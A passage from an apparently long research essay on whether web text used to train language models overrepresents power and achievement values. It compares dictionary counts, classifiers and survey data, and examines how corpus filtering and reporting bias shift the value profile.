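A poor classifier could still give a good total if its false alarms and its misses happened to cancel out:

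sentences flagged = sentences truly labelled × recall ÷ precision

A classifier's F1 score doesn't show whether it flags too many or too few sentences. A classifier with a recall of .5 and a precision of .3 has an F1 of .375 and flags 67 per cent too many. If the two figures are swapped, F1 stays the same but the classifier flags 40 per cent too few. In their study of higher-order values, Yeste and Rosso set each classifier's cut-off to find as many labels as possible while keeping precision at .40 or more on a separate set of sentences. This makes sense for finding rare values, but it isn't designed to produce correct totals. To get a corpus value profile from a classifier, researchers would have to measure its precision and recall for each value on a sample of the text in question, then correct the counts.

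The human labels give a profile without this problem. There are about 58 labels per hundred training sentences. The two kinds of power make up 16 per cent of the labels and achievement 11 per cent. If one merges the 19 values into the original ten, only security has a larger share than power. But these are political texts, which are partly about power and resources, so the profile can't represent the whole web.

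Classifiers trained on political news can also misread other subjects. One labelled a report that house prices had risen by less than 1 per cent as expressing achievement, apparently because of the language of rising prices, although the annotators had found that it expressed no value. The classifier no longer made this error when it was given the whole article and some value definitions. Similar errors on business pages would inflate the counts for the values that people suspect the web of overstating.

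### Language models as annotators

A language model can label text without training examples if the prompt defines the values. Yeste and Rosso tried this with three open models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from 12 to 123 billion parameters. The models' F1 scores, averaged over all 19 values, ranged from .17 to .24. A much smaller classifier trained on the labelled sentences reached .31. Yeste and Rosso regard the language models' scores as a lower bound, since examples or better prompts might have raised them.

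The models did better when the prompt also included short notes on how to tell neighbouring values apart. When they were given the whole document, the notes helped most with power–resources in all three models. Yeste and Rosso also tried randomly picked notes with the 12-billion-parameter model. These hardly helped, so it seems to matter that the notes fit the sentence.

Agreement between models and people appears higher when the task is easier. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) used 1,000 short Russian texts for which two language models had agreed on the main value. Twelve people then judged the texts, two per text, by choosing the most prominent of the ten values. They chose the models' label in 78 per cent of their judgements. Both people chose it for 61 per cent of the texts, and at least one did for 95 per cent.

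The two annotators agreed with each other on 62 per cent of the texts. This means that they agreed on a label different from the models' for only about 13 of the 1,000 texts. When annotators disagreed with the models, they usually disagreed with each other too, which suggests ambiguous texts more than a mistake shared by the models. But two models had already agreed on a label for every text, and the annotators had to pick a value, whereas about half of the sentences in ValuesML express none.

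Confusions tend to occur between values that are close in meaning. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals that people and language models draw from stories, used two language models to assign Schwartz's values to those morals. Annotators agreed most when the value was explicit in the moral, as with cooperation or sacrifice. Many disagreements were over morals that could plausibly fit several values. Power is next to achievement and security on Schwartz's circle, so it is likely to be confused with those two values.

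Some disagreements between annotators come from differences in definitions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that detects values in advice. After its developers adjusted the definitions, the model's agreement with human annotators reached about .6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their definition of power covers authority, influence, control and "social/professional standing". ValuesML has a separate label, face, for public image. One annotator could therefore label a post about wanting a more prestigious job title as power, and another could label it as face or achievement, without either making an error.

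### One passage, scored two ways

The following invented passage has exactly 50 words:

> The storm cut the power supply, and the old lead pipes burst overnight. The chairman used the confusion to force out his partners and take over the family firm. His ambition disgusts everyone who works here. The night crew carried the neighbours to safety with no thought of reward.

The table compares a count based on Bardi and colleagues' thirty words with the labels a careful reader might give under the ValuesML definitions.

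| Sentence | Words on the list | Plausible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | "power" (power) | None, or personal security constrained |
| Chairman | None | Power–dominance and power–resources attained |
| Ambition | "ambition" (achievement) | Achievement if read alone, power–dominance in context |
| Night crew | "safety" (security) | Benevolence–caring and personal security attained |

By word count, power, achievement and security each account for one word in 50, or 2 per cent, so value words make up 6 per cent of the passage. The Personal Values Dictionary formula gives −4 for these three values and −6 for the other seven. Under the original newspaper rule, the passage would contain no values, because none of the values has all three of its words there.

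The word count finds one mention of power, which is a false match, and misses the chairman's takeover because that sentence contains none of the thirty words. A longer list would probably match a word in that sentence, but it would also introduce new errors. Given the scores above, a real classifier might not do as well as the careful reader.

#### Double meanings

"Power supply" is about electricity. "Lead" isn't among the thirty words, but a longer list might include it as a power word, and the lead pipes would then double the power count. Without "lead", though, the count misses sentences like "she wants to lead the party", which expresses a wish for power.

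In Ponizovskiy and colleagues' dictionary, "act" counts as a self-direction word, which distorts the scores of plays. They advise researchers to check the list for such words before using it, and they expect the number of words to offset most of the errors. That works if the errors affect all values about equally, but "power" has technical meanings in electricity, computing and mathematics, while "kindness" is almost always used in its ordinary sense. Because the web is full of manuals and product pages, double meanings would probably inflate scores for power more than scores for benevolence.

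#### Naming a value and approving of it

The passage condemns the chairman, but neither column of the table shows this. The label "attained" records that he got the firm, and an admiring profile in a business magazine would receive the same label for the same event. Once researchers merge "attained" and "constrained", a sentence about his failure would also count the same.

The Personal Values Dictionary is designed to count words related to a value whether or not the writer approves of what they describe. Ponizovskiy and colleagues expect someone who cares about security to use both "safe" and "dangerous" more often, so both words count towards security. This is reasonable for security, since people who fear danger want safety, but less convincing for power, because someone who keeps writing about tyrants may care mostly about justice.

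They also tested whether rules for handling words such as "not", "very" and "but" in the essays would help. The average correlation with the essay writers' own ratings fell slightly, from .16 to .14. The correlation for power rose from −.02 to .04, still close to zero. These rules would not have caught "disgusts".

A better method would also label each mention of a value by whether the writer approves of the value, disapproves of it or only reports it. *Lessons Without Borders?* partly does this by counting the morals that relate positively to a value. But a moral usually recommends something, so it is easier to judge whether a moral supports or opposes a value than whether a news story or forum post does.

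### Comparing one value with another

A corpus value profile compares different values with each other, which is harder than comparing the same value in two texts because the word lists differ in length. In the Personal Values Dictionary, they range from 85 words for security to 140 for self-direction. If a writer drew words from the dictionary at random, self-direction would receive 13 per cent of the mentions, power just under 10 per cent and achievement 8 per cent, regardless of what the writer valued.

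Differences in everyday frequency matter more, as the example of "strength" and "kindness" shows. Subtracting the share of all value words doesn't remove these differences, because the formula subtracts the same amount from every value. The validation studies avoid the problem by comparing authors with each other on the same word list. The dictionary can therefore show that one website uses more achievement words than another, but not that a website gives achievement more weight than benevolence.

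Researchers can partly correct for this by dividing each value's rate by its rate in a reference corpus. Suppose power words make up 0.8 per cent of the words on a forum and 0.5 per cent of those in a large collection of ordinary English, while benevolence words make up 0.3 per cent of both. The ratios are 1.6 and 1.0, so power words are unusually common on the forum. The result depends on the reference corpus, and if that corpus also contains a lot of talk about power, frequent talk about power on the forum will look ordinary.

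Classifiers and language models label whole sentences, so they don't depend on word frequency in the same way. A related problem is that their accuracy differs between values. In the ValuesML tests, the best F1 ranged from .133 for avoiding upsetting other people to .594 for protecting nature.

The theory can also influence the counts. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso made a classifier less willing to give one sentence two labels from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. This made the labels fit the theory better without lowering F1. But Bardi and colleagues found signs that newspapers mention opposing values together, which they attributed to contrasts and to debates such as the one over abortion. The classifier might drop a correct label in such sentences.

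### Languages other than English

Both word lists are based on American English. Bardi and colleagues say that others could use their procedure to build lists for other languages, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues were working on a German version when they published the dictionary. Translating the words one by one would not be enough, because double meanings and everyday frequencies differ between languages. German has separate words for the metal lead (*Blei*) and the verb "to lead" (*führen*), but *Macht* can mean "power" or, at the start of a sentence, "makes".

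ValuesML covers more languages, with articles and manifestos in nine, but the accuracy figures above are for its machine translation into English. Translation may remove some of the cues that the original annotators relied on, and the figures don't measure how well a classifier would do on the original texts.

Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, examined how the choice of language model, prompt and instruction language affects the labelling of non-English social media posts. They calibrate a language model's labels and then train a smaller classifier on them, which makes it practical to label very large collections. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* provides another test outside English, but its 1,000 Russian texts are short descriptions of situations and far less varied than the Russian web.

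## What web text contains and who wrote it

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that collects web pages and publishes them for anyone to use. Developers discard most of it before training. They choose what to keep mainly by how well the resulting models do on tests, but these choices also affect how much text about power and achievement ends up in the training data.

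### From crawl to corpus

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, started with 1.64 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. Applying simple cleaning rules and removing duplicates left 200 billion, or 12 per cent. For each training run they then selected about 30 billion of these, less than 2 per cent of the original text.

The first step, extraction, reduces a web page to its text. If a watch advertisement conveys prestige through a photograph of a yacht, only the watch's model number may remain. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *AboutMe*, a study of 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page. Many pages from fashion sites and online shops contained little except product names and specifications, and had probably relied on pictures. Extraction may therefore remove some appeals to status, but nobody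 seems to have measured how many.

Cleaning rules then delete pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Lucy and colleagues applied the rules DeepMind used for its Gopher model. The rules deleted 47 per cent of pages from women's fashion sites and 40 per cent from online shops, but about 20 per cent from sites about law, insurance or financial services.

Deduplication removes repeated text. If fifty websites reprint a press release about a record year, the corpus may end up with one copy. But people also copy privacy policies and recipes, so it is hard to guess whether deduplication raises or lowers the share of achievement mentions.

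To build an English corpus, developers also run a program that scores how English each page is. One such program, CLD2, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of those pages mix languages, and in others the program misreads the names of products and places. Nearly 30 per cent of the East Asian sites were in a group about equipment and its quality, so this step may remove some manufacturers' self-promotion. Language filtering also affects which population the text should be compared with. The figures in this section on topics, page types and website owners describe English text and don't show how text in other languages differs.

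### Quality filters

The last step is to score the remaining pages for quality and keep the best. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. The researchers applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers.

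In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and sport pieces scored 25 points higher than food pieces. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A filter like this would tend to keep writing about other people competing and remove people's accounts of what they want for themselves.

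Among newer filters, FineWeb-Edu selects pages that a language model rates highly for educational value, while DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues sorted their corpus into 24 topics and 24 page types, then measured how each filter changed the proportions.

| Share of tokens, % | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
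|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Family, friends and community | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| *Page types* | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
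| Essays, profiles and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Organisations' own news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Four of these page types are mostly promotional: product pages, organisations' news, their "about" pages, and spam and advertisements. They make up 18.8 per cent of the cleaned crawl, 8.6 per cent after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 5.1 per cent after filtering with DCLM-fasttext. If achievement words made up 2 per cent of the words on promotional pages and 0.5 per cent elsewhere, their overall share would fall from 0.78 per cent to 0.63 per cent with FineWeb-Edu and 0.58 per cent with DCLM-fasttext, a drop of a fifth to a quarter.

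Mentions of power may well go up instead. Politics, history, and crime and law make up 13.3 per cent of the cleaned crawl, but 19.7 per cent after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 18.9 per cent with DCLM-fasttext. These topics deal with rulers, elections, wars and courts, and annotators of political texts found power among the values mentioned most often. The same filter could therefore lower the share of achievement mentions and raise that of power mentions, and a combined self-enhancement score might hardly change.

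This is a guess based on topics and page types, but a filter also selects among the pages within each of them. Wettig and colleagues tested how much that selection matters by matching each filter's proportions of topics and page types while picking the pages at random. The new proportions alone gave 84 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in test scores, but only 35 per cent of DCLM-fasttext's. The politics pages left after filtering, particularly by DCLM-fasttext, may therefore be quite unlike those in the unfiltered text.

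### Business, self-promotion and news

Finance and business is the third-largest of the 24 topics in the cleaned crawl, after entertainment and politics. Its share is 7.5 per cent, nearly twice what an even split would give. This share doesn't measure how often the text expresses power or achievement values. A guide to filling in a tax return counts as finance and business but may mention no values, and a report about a cup final may emphasise achievement but counts as sport.

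Self-promotion is also common, making up nearly a fifth of the cleaned crawl by the count above. That figure excludes promotional writing on other types of page, such as a consultant's blog about her own success. But personal blogs alone contain more text than the four promotional page types together. By these numbers, web text is not mainly companies praising themselves, and that description fits filtered corpora even less.

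News made up a much larger share of some older corpora. OpenWebText, a public copy of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2, contains pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 per cent of its 311,000 websites supplied 75 per cent of its documents, and that mainstream news dominated. Filters trained to find similar pages reproduce this emphasis in new corpora. When Lucy and colleagues used such a filter to keep the top-scoring 10 per cent of all pages, it kept 32 per cent of the pages from news and media sites.

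In the newer corpora, filtering reduces the share of news articles, but not necessarily the share of journalism. Wettig and colleagues put long reads, profiles, editorials and obituaries in a separate category with essays and memoirs, and that category's share roughly doubles under FineWeb-Edu. The combined share of the two categories rises from 15.6 per cent to 20.4 per cent under FineWeb-Edu and falls to 14.9 per cent under DCLM-fasttext. Because profiles and obituaries are often about what someone accomplished, they could keep the number of achievement mentions high even as company news disappears.

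### Who the authors are

Of the 10.3 million websites that Lucy and colleagues studied, 7.7 million belong to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. The organisations include churches, charities and universities as well as companies. Among individuals who name a role, the largest group, with 1.1 million websites, works in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. The sites name the United States, the United Kingdom and India more often than any other countries. These figures exclude websites without an "about" page and people who only post on other people's sites.

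Filtering changes this group of authors a little. The Gopher rules removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages. Most of the other filters also removed a larger share of organisations' pages, even when Lucy and colleagues compared sites on the same topic. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the quality filters.

Gururangan and colleagues found that school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher, but where local home values were twice as high, scores were only 1 percentage point higher. Together, the social and school characteristics in their model explained 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

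Reddit has influenced corpora both as a source of text and through the links its users vote for. Gururangan and colleagues cite survey figures from 2016 in which 71 per cent of its users were men and 59 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Younger people rate achievement higher than older people do, and men rate power higher than women do. Any excess of these values in text from Reddit could therefore shrink if researchers compared the text with survey answers from young men instead of all adults.

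### Do managers want power more than other people?

People who write about business may also care more about power and success than most people. Managers are an imperfect stand-in for these writers, but there is good survey data on managers. *Social Position and Personal Versus Social Focus* (Cisłak, Wójcik and Białobrzeska, 2022) compared managers with eight other occupational groups, using data from 48,105 respondents to the 2012 European Social Survey in 29 countries.

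They expected managers to see themselves as higher in society, and people who see themselves that way to give more weight to self-enhancement. Both turned out to be true. On a ladder from 0 to 10, managers placed themselves about 1.6 steps above cleaners and helpers, the lowest group. Each step up went with 0.04 points more self-enhancement on the survey's six-point scale. Allowing for rounding, multiplying these figures gives a difference of 0.07 points between managers and cleaners. Managers differed less from most other groups, and didn't differ significantly from professionals.

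A difference of 0.07 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the same survey, the average respondent rated power 0.80 points below their own average across all values. Even if managers had written the entire web, the 0.07-point difference would hardly explain a large excess of power and achievement mentions.

However, Cisłak and colleagues averaged power and achievement with hedonism, the value of pleasure for oneself, which could hide a larger difference in power alone. Their occupational codes also don't cover owners, so founders who write about building large companies may not be in the data. The study can't show whether becoming a manager changes people's values or whether people with such values become managers, but that matters little for this question.

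An author's own values may also have little to do with the text. A copywriter who cares little about success will still call a client "award-winning" if the client pays for it. People change how they write even when they aren't paid to. *Collective self-understanding* (Cork, Everson and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which the same person wrote in a different style as a parent than as a feminist, even after the researchers had controlled for topic. That research was about style, not values, but it suggests that what people write depends partly on the role they are writing in.

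### Counting by word, page or author

Suppose a corpus contains 100 websites. Ten are company sites with 9,000 words each, and 2 per cent of those words are about achievement. The other ninety are personal sites with 1,000 words each, of which 0.5 per cent are about achievement. Each group contributes 90,000 words.

By word, the share of achievement is (1,800 + 450) ÷ 180,000 = 1.25 per cent. If every website counts equally, the share is (10 × 2 + 90 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.65 per cent, about half as much. If each company spreads the same text over 30 short pages and each personal site has a single long page, the average share per page is 1.65 per cent.

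The difference between weighting by document and weighting by website can be just as large in real corpora. In OpenWebText, 1 per cent of the websites supply three quarters of the documents. If 2 per cent of the documents on those websites and 1 per cent of the documents elsewhere were mainly about power, the share would be 1.75 per cent with every document weighted equally and 1.01 per cent with every website weighted equally.

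Counting each website once could give organisations, including companies, more weight than counting words does. Organisations own three quarters of the websites in Lucy and colleagues' data, and their pages tend to be shorter than those of individuals.

A survey counts each person once, so counting web text by author is closest to a population baseline, although a company is not a person and may employ many writers. Counting words or tokens better describes what a model learns from, since training processes all of them. But the proportions in the published corpus may differ from those used in training, because developers can repeat some parts and leave out others. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of topics that would give the best results on two standard tests. The resulting mixture reduced finance and business from 7.5 to 3.5 per cent and increased science and technology from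 4.1 to 25.5 per cent.

### Value profiles of real text

No one appears to have published a profile of Schwartz's values for Common Crawl, or for C4, FineWeb or Dolma, three open corpora built wholly or mainly from it. The closest substitute comes from Fischer and colleagues, who looked up the terms of a value dictionary in a list of the 333,333 most common words on the English-language web to provide a comparison for ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could produce a proper profile using the 200 billion tokens that Wettig and colleagues have released with labels for topic and page type. They could sample each category, have people label the values in the samples, and weight the results by category size.

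#### Reddit

Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) built value profiles of Reddit communities in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*. They used classifiers to label nearly 9 million posts and comments from 11,616 communities, all written between January and August 2022. One classifier estimated the probability that a post expressed each of the ten values. If the probability was above one half, a second classifier judged whether the post was for or against the value. A community's score is the average over its posts.

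The communities that expressed achievement most strongly included ones for start-ups, résumés and Xbox achievements. Those that expressed power most strongly included ones about geopolitics, dividends and getting out of debt. These results make sense but also show how broad "power" is. Someone who wants to pay off a credit card probably wants security more than control over resources, and someone who discusses a foreign war may not want power at all.

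Borenstein and colleagues sampled at most 1,000 posts and comments from each community, so a huge community counts about as much as a medium-sized one. They also left out posts with fewer than ten upvotes. Their data therefore describe what is popular in a typical community, which may differ from what Reddit contributes to a training corpus.

*Whose Values?* (2025) reviews an earlier project that counted by author instead. That project used 11.4 million comments to build separate profiles for 19,000 Reddit users, and found that differences between users' values were associated with how much they disagreed. The paper also describes an experiment in which language models rewrote constructive comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads. The rewritten comments expressed more benevolence and universalism. If many people edit their posts this way, the values in web text could shift even if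 the same people are writing it.

Borenstein and colleagues also compared Reddit posts from 32 countries with Schwartz and Cieciuch's survey averages, to check whether people express a value more on Reddit in countries where they rate it highly in surveys. The correlation was −.16 for achievement and −.21 for power, with an average of −.03 over all ten values. With 32 countries, correlations this small could easily be due to chance. The method did better with tradition in the United States, where the tradition scores of the states' communities correlated .63 with how religious the states are. Reddit is therefore a poor guide to how countries differ in power and achievement values. These correlations don't show whether people on Reddit as a whole talk about these values too much.

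#### Two Turkish children's channels

In *Partial substitution in the hidden curriculum of children's media*, Şimşek (2026) counted value words in 284 episodes from two Turkish public children's channels, one general and one religious. The transcripts contain about 225,000 words, split almost evenly between the channels.

| Mentions per million words | General channel | Religious channel |
|---|---|---|
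| Power | 1,071 | 1,458 |
| Achievement | 2,974 | 2,178 |
| Benevolence | 8,585 | 11,630 |
| Tradition | 3,354 | 8,376 |

Benevolence ranks first among the ten values on both channels, and power ranks ninth, ahead of only conformity. Power accounts for about 3 per cent of all value mentions on each channel. Achievement accounts for 9 per cent on the general channel and 5 per cent on the religious one. The ranking of benevolence and power is almost the reverse of that in the American newspaper counts, where power words were far more common than benevolence words. Power can evidently rank near the bottom in text, at least when adults write it for children, but some of the contrast may come from differences between the word lists.

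The unit of analysis also affects this comparison. The religious channel mentions benevolence about a third more often, and this difference looks very reliable in a test that treats every word as a separate observation. But the words come from only twelve series per channel, and a series about friendship will repeat the same words. When Şimşek compared the series instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = .47). Power words were also the most unevenly spread across the series of any value's words, so adding or dropping one series about a sultan could noticeably change the result.

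## What would count as overrepresentation

The suspicion that web text gives achievement too much weight rests on a short argument:

1. People write about what they value.
2. Web text mentions achievement more than its middling rank in surveys would suggest.
3. So web text overrepresents achievement.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that a representative group of people, writing freely, would mention values in the same order in which they rate them. If that is false, ordinary people might write about achievement most often online even though they rate other values higher.

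### The first two premises

The first premise could mean that people who care more about achievement than their neighbours also write about it more, or that each person writes most about the values that matter most to them. The argument depends on the second reading, because it compares achievement with other values rather than one writer with another. The validation of the Personal Values Dictionary mostly tested the first reading and found weak correlations.

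The second premise is still a guess, because nobody seems to have published a value profile of a large web corpus. It also compares two different kinds of number. Achievement might score 0.08 points above people's average rating in a survey and make up 12 per cent of value mentions in a word count, but neither figure can be called larger than the other. Comparing ranks avoids this problem but doesn't show how close together the values are.

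### The same people, writing and rating

Researchers can test the missing premise by having the same people write something and fill in a values questionnaire. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, did this with three groups of psychology students in New Zealand.

One group of 106 students wrote about a positive experience and a great challenge they had faced. Another group of 152 described the seven memories most central to their lives, as if to a new friend they trusted completely. Both groups then completed the 57-item portrait questionnaire. The researchers counted words from the Personal Values Dictionary and divided each value's count by the student's total for all ten values.

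The table gives average centred ratings and average shares of value words, with ranks in brackets. The three values tied at 5 per cent in the last column are ranked by word count.

| Value | Rating, experiences group | Text, experiences group | Rating, memories group | Text, memories group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.66 (1) | 25% (1) | 0.80 (1) | 31% (1) |
| Hedonism | 0.55 (2) | 8% (5) | 0.61 (2) | 11% (4) |
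| Universalism | 0.47 (3) | 6% (7) | 0.55 (3) | 5% (6) |
| Self-direction | 0.35 (4) | 15% (3) | 0.47 (4) | 17% (2) |
| Achievement | 0.26 (5) | 19% (2) | 0.05 (6) | 12% (3) |
| Stimulation | 0.06 (6) | 12% (4) | 0.02 (7) | 8% (5) |
| Security | 0.00 (7) | 3% (9) | 0.10 (5) | 5% (7) |
| Conformity | −0.24 (8) | 7% (6) | −0.05 (8) | 3% (9) |
| Tradition | −1.15 (9) | 2% (10) | −1.18 (9) | 2% (10) |
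| Power | −1.16 (10) | 5% (8) | −1.66 (10) | 5% (8) |

Achievement ranks fifth and sixth in the ratings but second and third in the texts. Power comes last in both sets of ratings but eighth in both sets of texts. Across the ten values, the average ratings correlate with the average word counts at .62 in the experiences group and .57 in the memories group.

So a gap appears even though the writers and the survey respondents are the same people. If someone published these life stories as a corpus, it would count as overrepresenting achievement under the short argument, but an unusual group of authors would not be the cause. The *mode gap* is this difference between what the same people write about and what they rate as important.

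The ranks make the gap look somewhat clearer than it is. In the memories group, the ratings for security, achievement, stimulation and conformity are within 0.15 points of each other, so achievement could easily have ranked fifth or eighth. The shares are more convincing, because those students rated security slightly higher than achievement but used more than twice as many achievement words as security words.

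Achievement is one of several values whose rank changes. Universalism drops from third in the ratings to seventh and sixth in the texts, and hedonism drops too. This evidence could equally support the claim that life stories underrepresent tolerance and concern for nature.

Part of the gap may come from the dictionary. Some achievement words may be common in everyday English, and Fischer and colleagues say they can't rule this out. The length of the word lists can't explain the achievement result, because the 88 achievement words make up 8 per cent of the dictionary but 19 per cent of the matches in the experiences group. The counts for power are also small. Students in the experiences group wrote 490 words on average, of which about 31 were in the dictionary and 1.4 were power words.

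#### Why achievement features in life stories

Fischer and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of episode people choose to tell. Life stories are often about solving a problem, and overcoming an obstacle usually means succeeding by social standards, which is how Schwartz defines achievement. A student who cares more about her friends than her marks may still write about the exam she nearly failed, because it gives her a story to tell.

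The difference between the two groups fits this explanation. Achievement's share was 19 per cent in the group where one of the two tasks asked students about a great challenge, and 12 per cent in the group that chose their own memories. The groups were made up of different students, but they came from similar introductory courses a year apart.

In a third study, 150 students wrote short stories about four pictures: a boxer, women in a laboratory, a couple by a river and a nightclub scene. Their value ratings resembled those of the other groups, with achievement fifth and power last. In the stories, achievement came second with 18 per cent of value words, almost level with benevolence. Power rose to fifth place with 10 per cent, twice its share in the life stories. Average ratings and average word counts correlated at .52.

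Fischer and colleagues suggest that students may read achievement into ambiguous pictures because it is on their minds. The pictures themselves seem a more likely cause. Pictures of a boxer and a laboratory prompt stories about winning and discovery, and the boxer probably also prompts words such as "strong" and "fight", whatever the writer values.

Students' word use was a weak guide to their individual values. Across the two groups that wrote life stories, the correlation between a student's use of words for a value and their rating of that value averaged .13 for power and .11 for achievement. In the memories group, the use of achievement words correlated with achievement ratings (.23), but slightly more strongly with hedonism ratings (.27). In the picture stories, the average correlation over all ten values was .01.

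All the participants were psychology students at a Western university, and all wrote before they rated. Describing a personal triumph might have raised their achievement ratings a few minutes later, in which case the true gap would be larger than the table shows. Reversing the order for half the participants would have shown whether this happened.

### Why people write about more than their priorities

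Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term *reporting bias* for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared nearly five times as often as "hugged", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

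In one of their examples, "won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, though most races have more losers than winners. Phrases for taking part, such as "ran in the race", appeared only 22,512 times in total. A program that counts achievement words in such text would find many mentions of success because people who lost mostly didn't write about it.

Gordon and Van Durme offer several hypotheses about the cause. People leave out what readers would expect anyway, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's arm. But the more people value something, the more likely they are to mention it, even when it is unsurprising. For example, a report on a forest fire will list the homes destroyed but not the chipmunks killed.

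That last hypothesis supports the first premise of the short argument, at least in part. People write about what matters to them and about what is out of the ordinary, and a word count mixes the two. Hardly anyone writes about making breakfast for their children every morning, which is an act of benevolence, but people do post about a promotion, which happens only a few times in a career. This should raise the count for achievement and lower it for benevolence. Benevolence still came first in the students' life stories, however, so the effect can't be very strong in that kind of writing.

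Research on reporting bias concerns events and physical facts, so applying it to values is an inference. Training a language model may also amplify the bias. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that an earlier generation of pretrained models was better than raw counts at judging common things that people rarely mention. However, the same models overestimated very rare things, which amplified the bias in their training text.

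#### Motives in stories and motives in questionnaires

Psychologists noticed a similar mismatch long before anyone studied web text. Since the 1950s, they have asked people to write stories about pictures and have coded the stories for motives such as achievement and power. McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger (1989) pointed out in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* that motives coded this way differ from the motives of the same name that people report having. They proposed that two separate systems guide behaviour. The implicit system is based on emotion and works largely outside awareness, while the explicit system consists of a person's self-image, values and goals.

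If they are right, implicit and explicit measures should hardly correlate. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people to test this. The estimated correlation was .13 overall, .14 for achievement, and .04 for power. The confidence interval for power ran from −.06 to .13, so the two kinds of power measure may be unrelated.

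Köllner and Schultheiss had predicted the low figure for power. They reasoned that people may have some insight into their wish for power but hide it in questionnaires because it sounds like dominance or aggression. The result fits their prediction, but the intervals for power and achievement overlap, so the evidence that power is a special case is weak.

These motives also differ somewhat from Schwartz's values. The need for achievement in this research is a capacity to enjoy mastering difficult tasks, which would fall nearer to self-direction in his refined theory. The need for power is the enjoyment of having an impact on others, so a good teacher might score high on it.

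A low correlation also doesn't by itself create a mode gap. If how much students mentioned achievement were unrelated to their ratings, the correlation would be zero, but the average share could still be 5 per cent or 25 per cent. The research on motives makes it plausible that stories and questionnaires measure different things. Unlike reporting bias and the choice of episodes, it gives no reason to expect achievement to come out higher in stories.

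A gap between questionnaire answers and stories doesn't show which measure is wrong. If people hide a wish for power in questionnaires but reveal it in stories, the stories are the better guide to what they want.

#### Lukewarm views leave few traces

People with mild opinions are hard to find in text. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared tweets and survey answers from the same 1,129 Americans on Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and Covid vaccines. Members of the research team read the tweets and judged where each person stood.

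When the annotators thought someone was against masks, lockdowns or vaccines, or for Trump, that person's survey answer matched more than 90 per cent of the time, excluding people who gave neutral answers. But the annotators identified almost none of the neutral people, who made up 44 per cent of respondents on vaccines and 37 per cent on lockdowns.

Joseph and colleagues trace the mismatches to three causes. People's views changed between the tweet and the survey, both respondents and annotators made mistakes, and the tweets and the questions were about slightly different things. For instance, parents who tweeted about the misery of teaching their children at home often still supported lockdowns.

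The same may be true of values. Most people rank achievement near the middle of their priorities. If they rarely write about it, text about achievement will come mainly from people who care about it a great deal or resent it.

### Four parts of the gap

The difference between a value's prominence in web text and its importance in a survey has four parts:

observed gap = author selection + mode gap + instrument error + remainder

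*Author selection* arises because the people who write web text have different values from the population. Young men on Reddit are one likely example. The *mode gap* would exist even if everyone wrote the same amount. *Instrument error* comes from the word list or classifier, as when a program counts "power supply" as a mention of power. The *remainder* is everything else, including paid promotion, copied pages, developers' filters and the mixture of genres.

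Only author selection and the remainder are reasons to call the web unrepresentative, because the mode gap applies to writing in general and instrument error comes from the researchers' tools.

For language models, the mode gap could matter just as much. A model trained on perfectly representative life stories might still portray people as caring more about achievement than they say they do. That's a fair concern, but it applies to learning values from any text, and choosing better websites wouldn't fix it. It is separate from the claim that the web overrepresents some people or subjects.

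### A definition

A fair benchmark for web text is therefore other text, written by a population whose values researchers have also measured:

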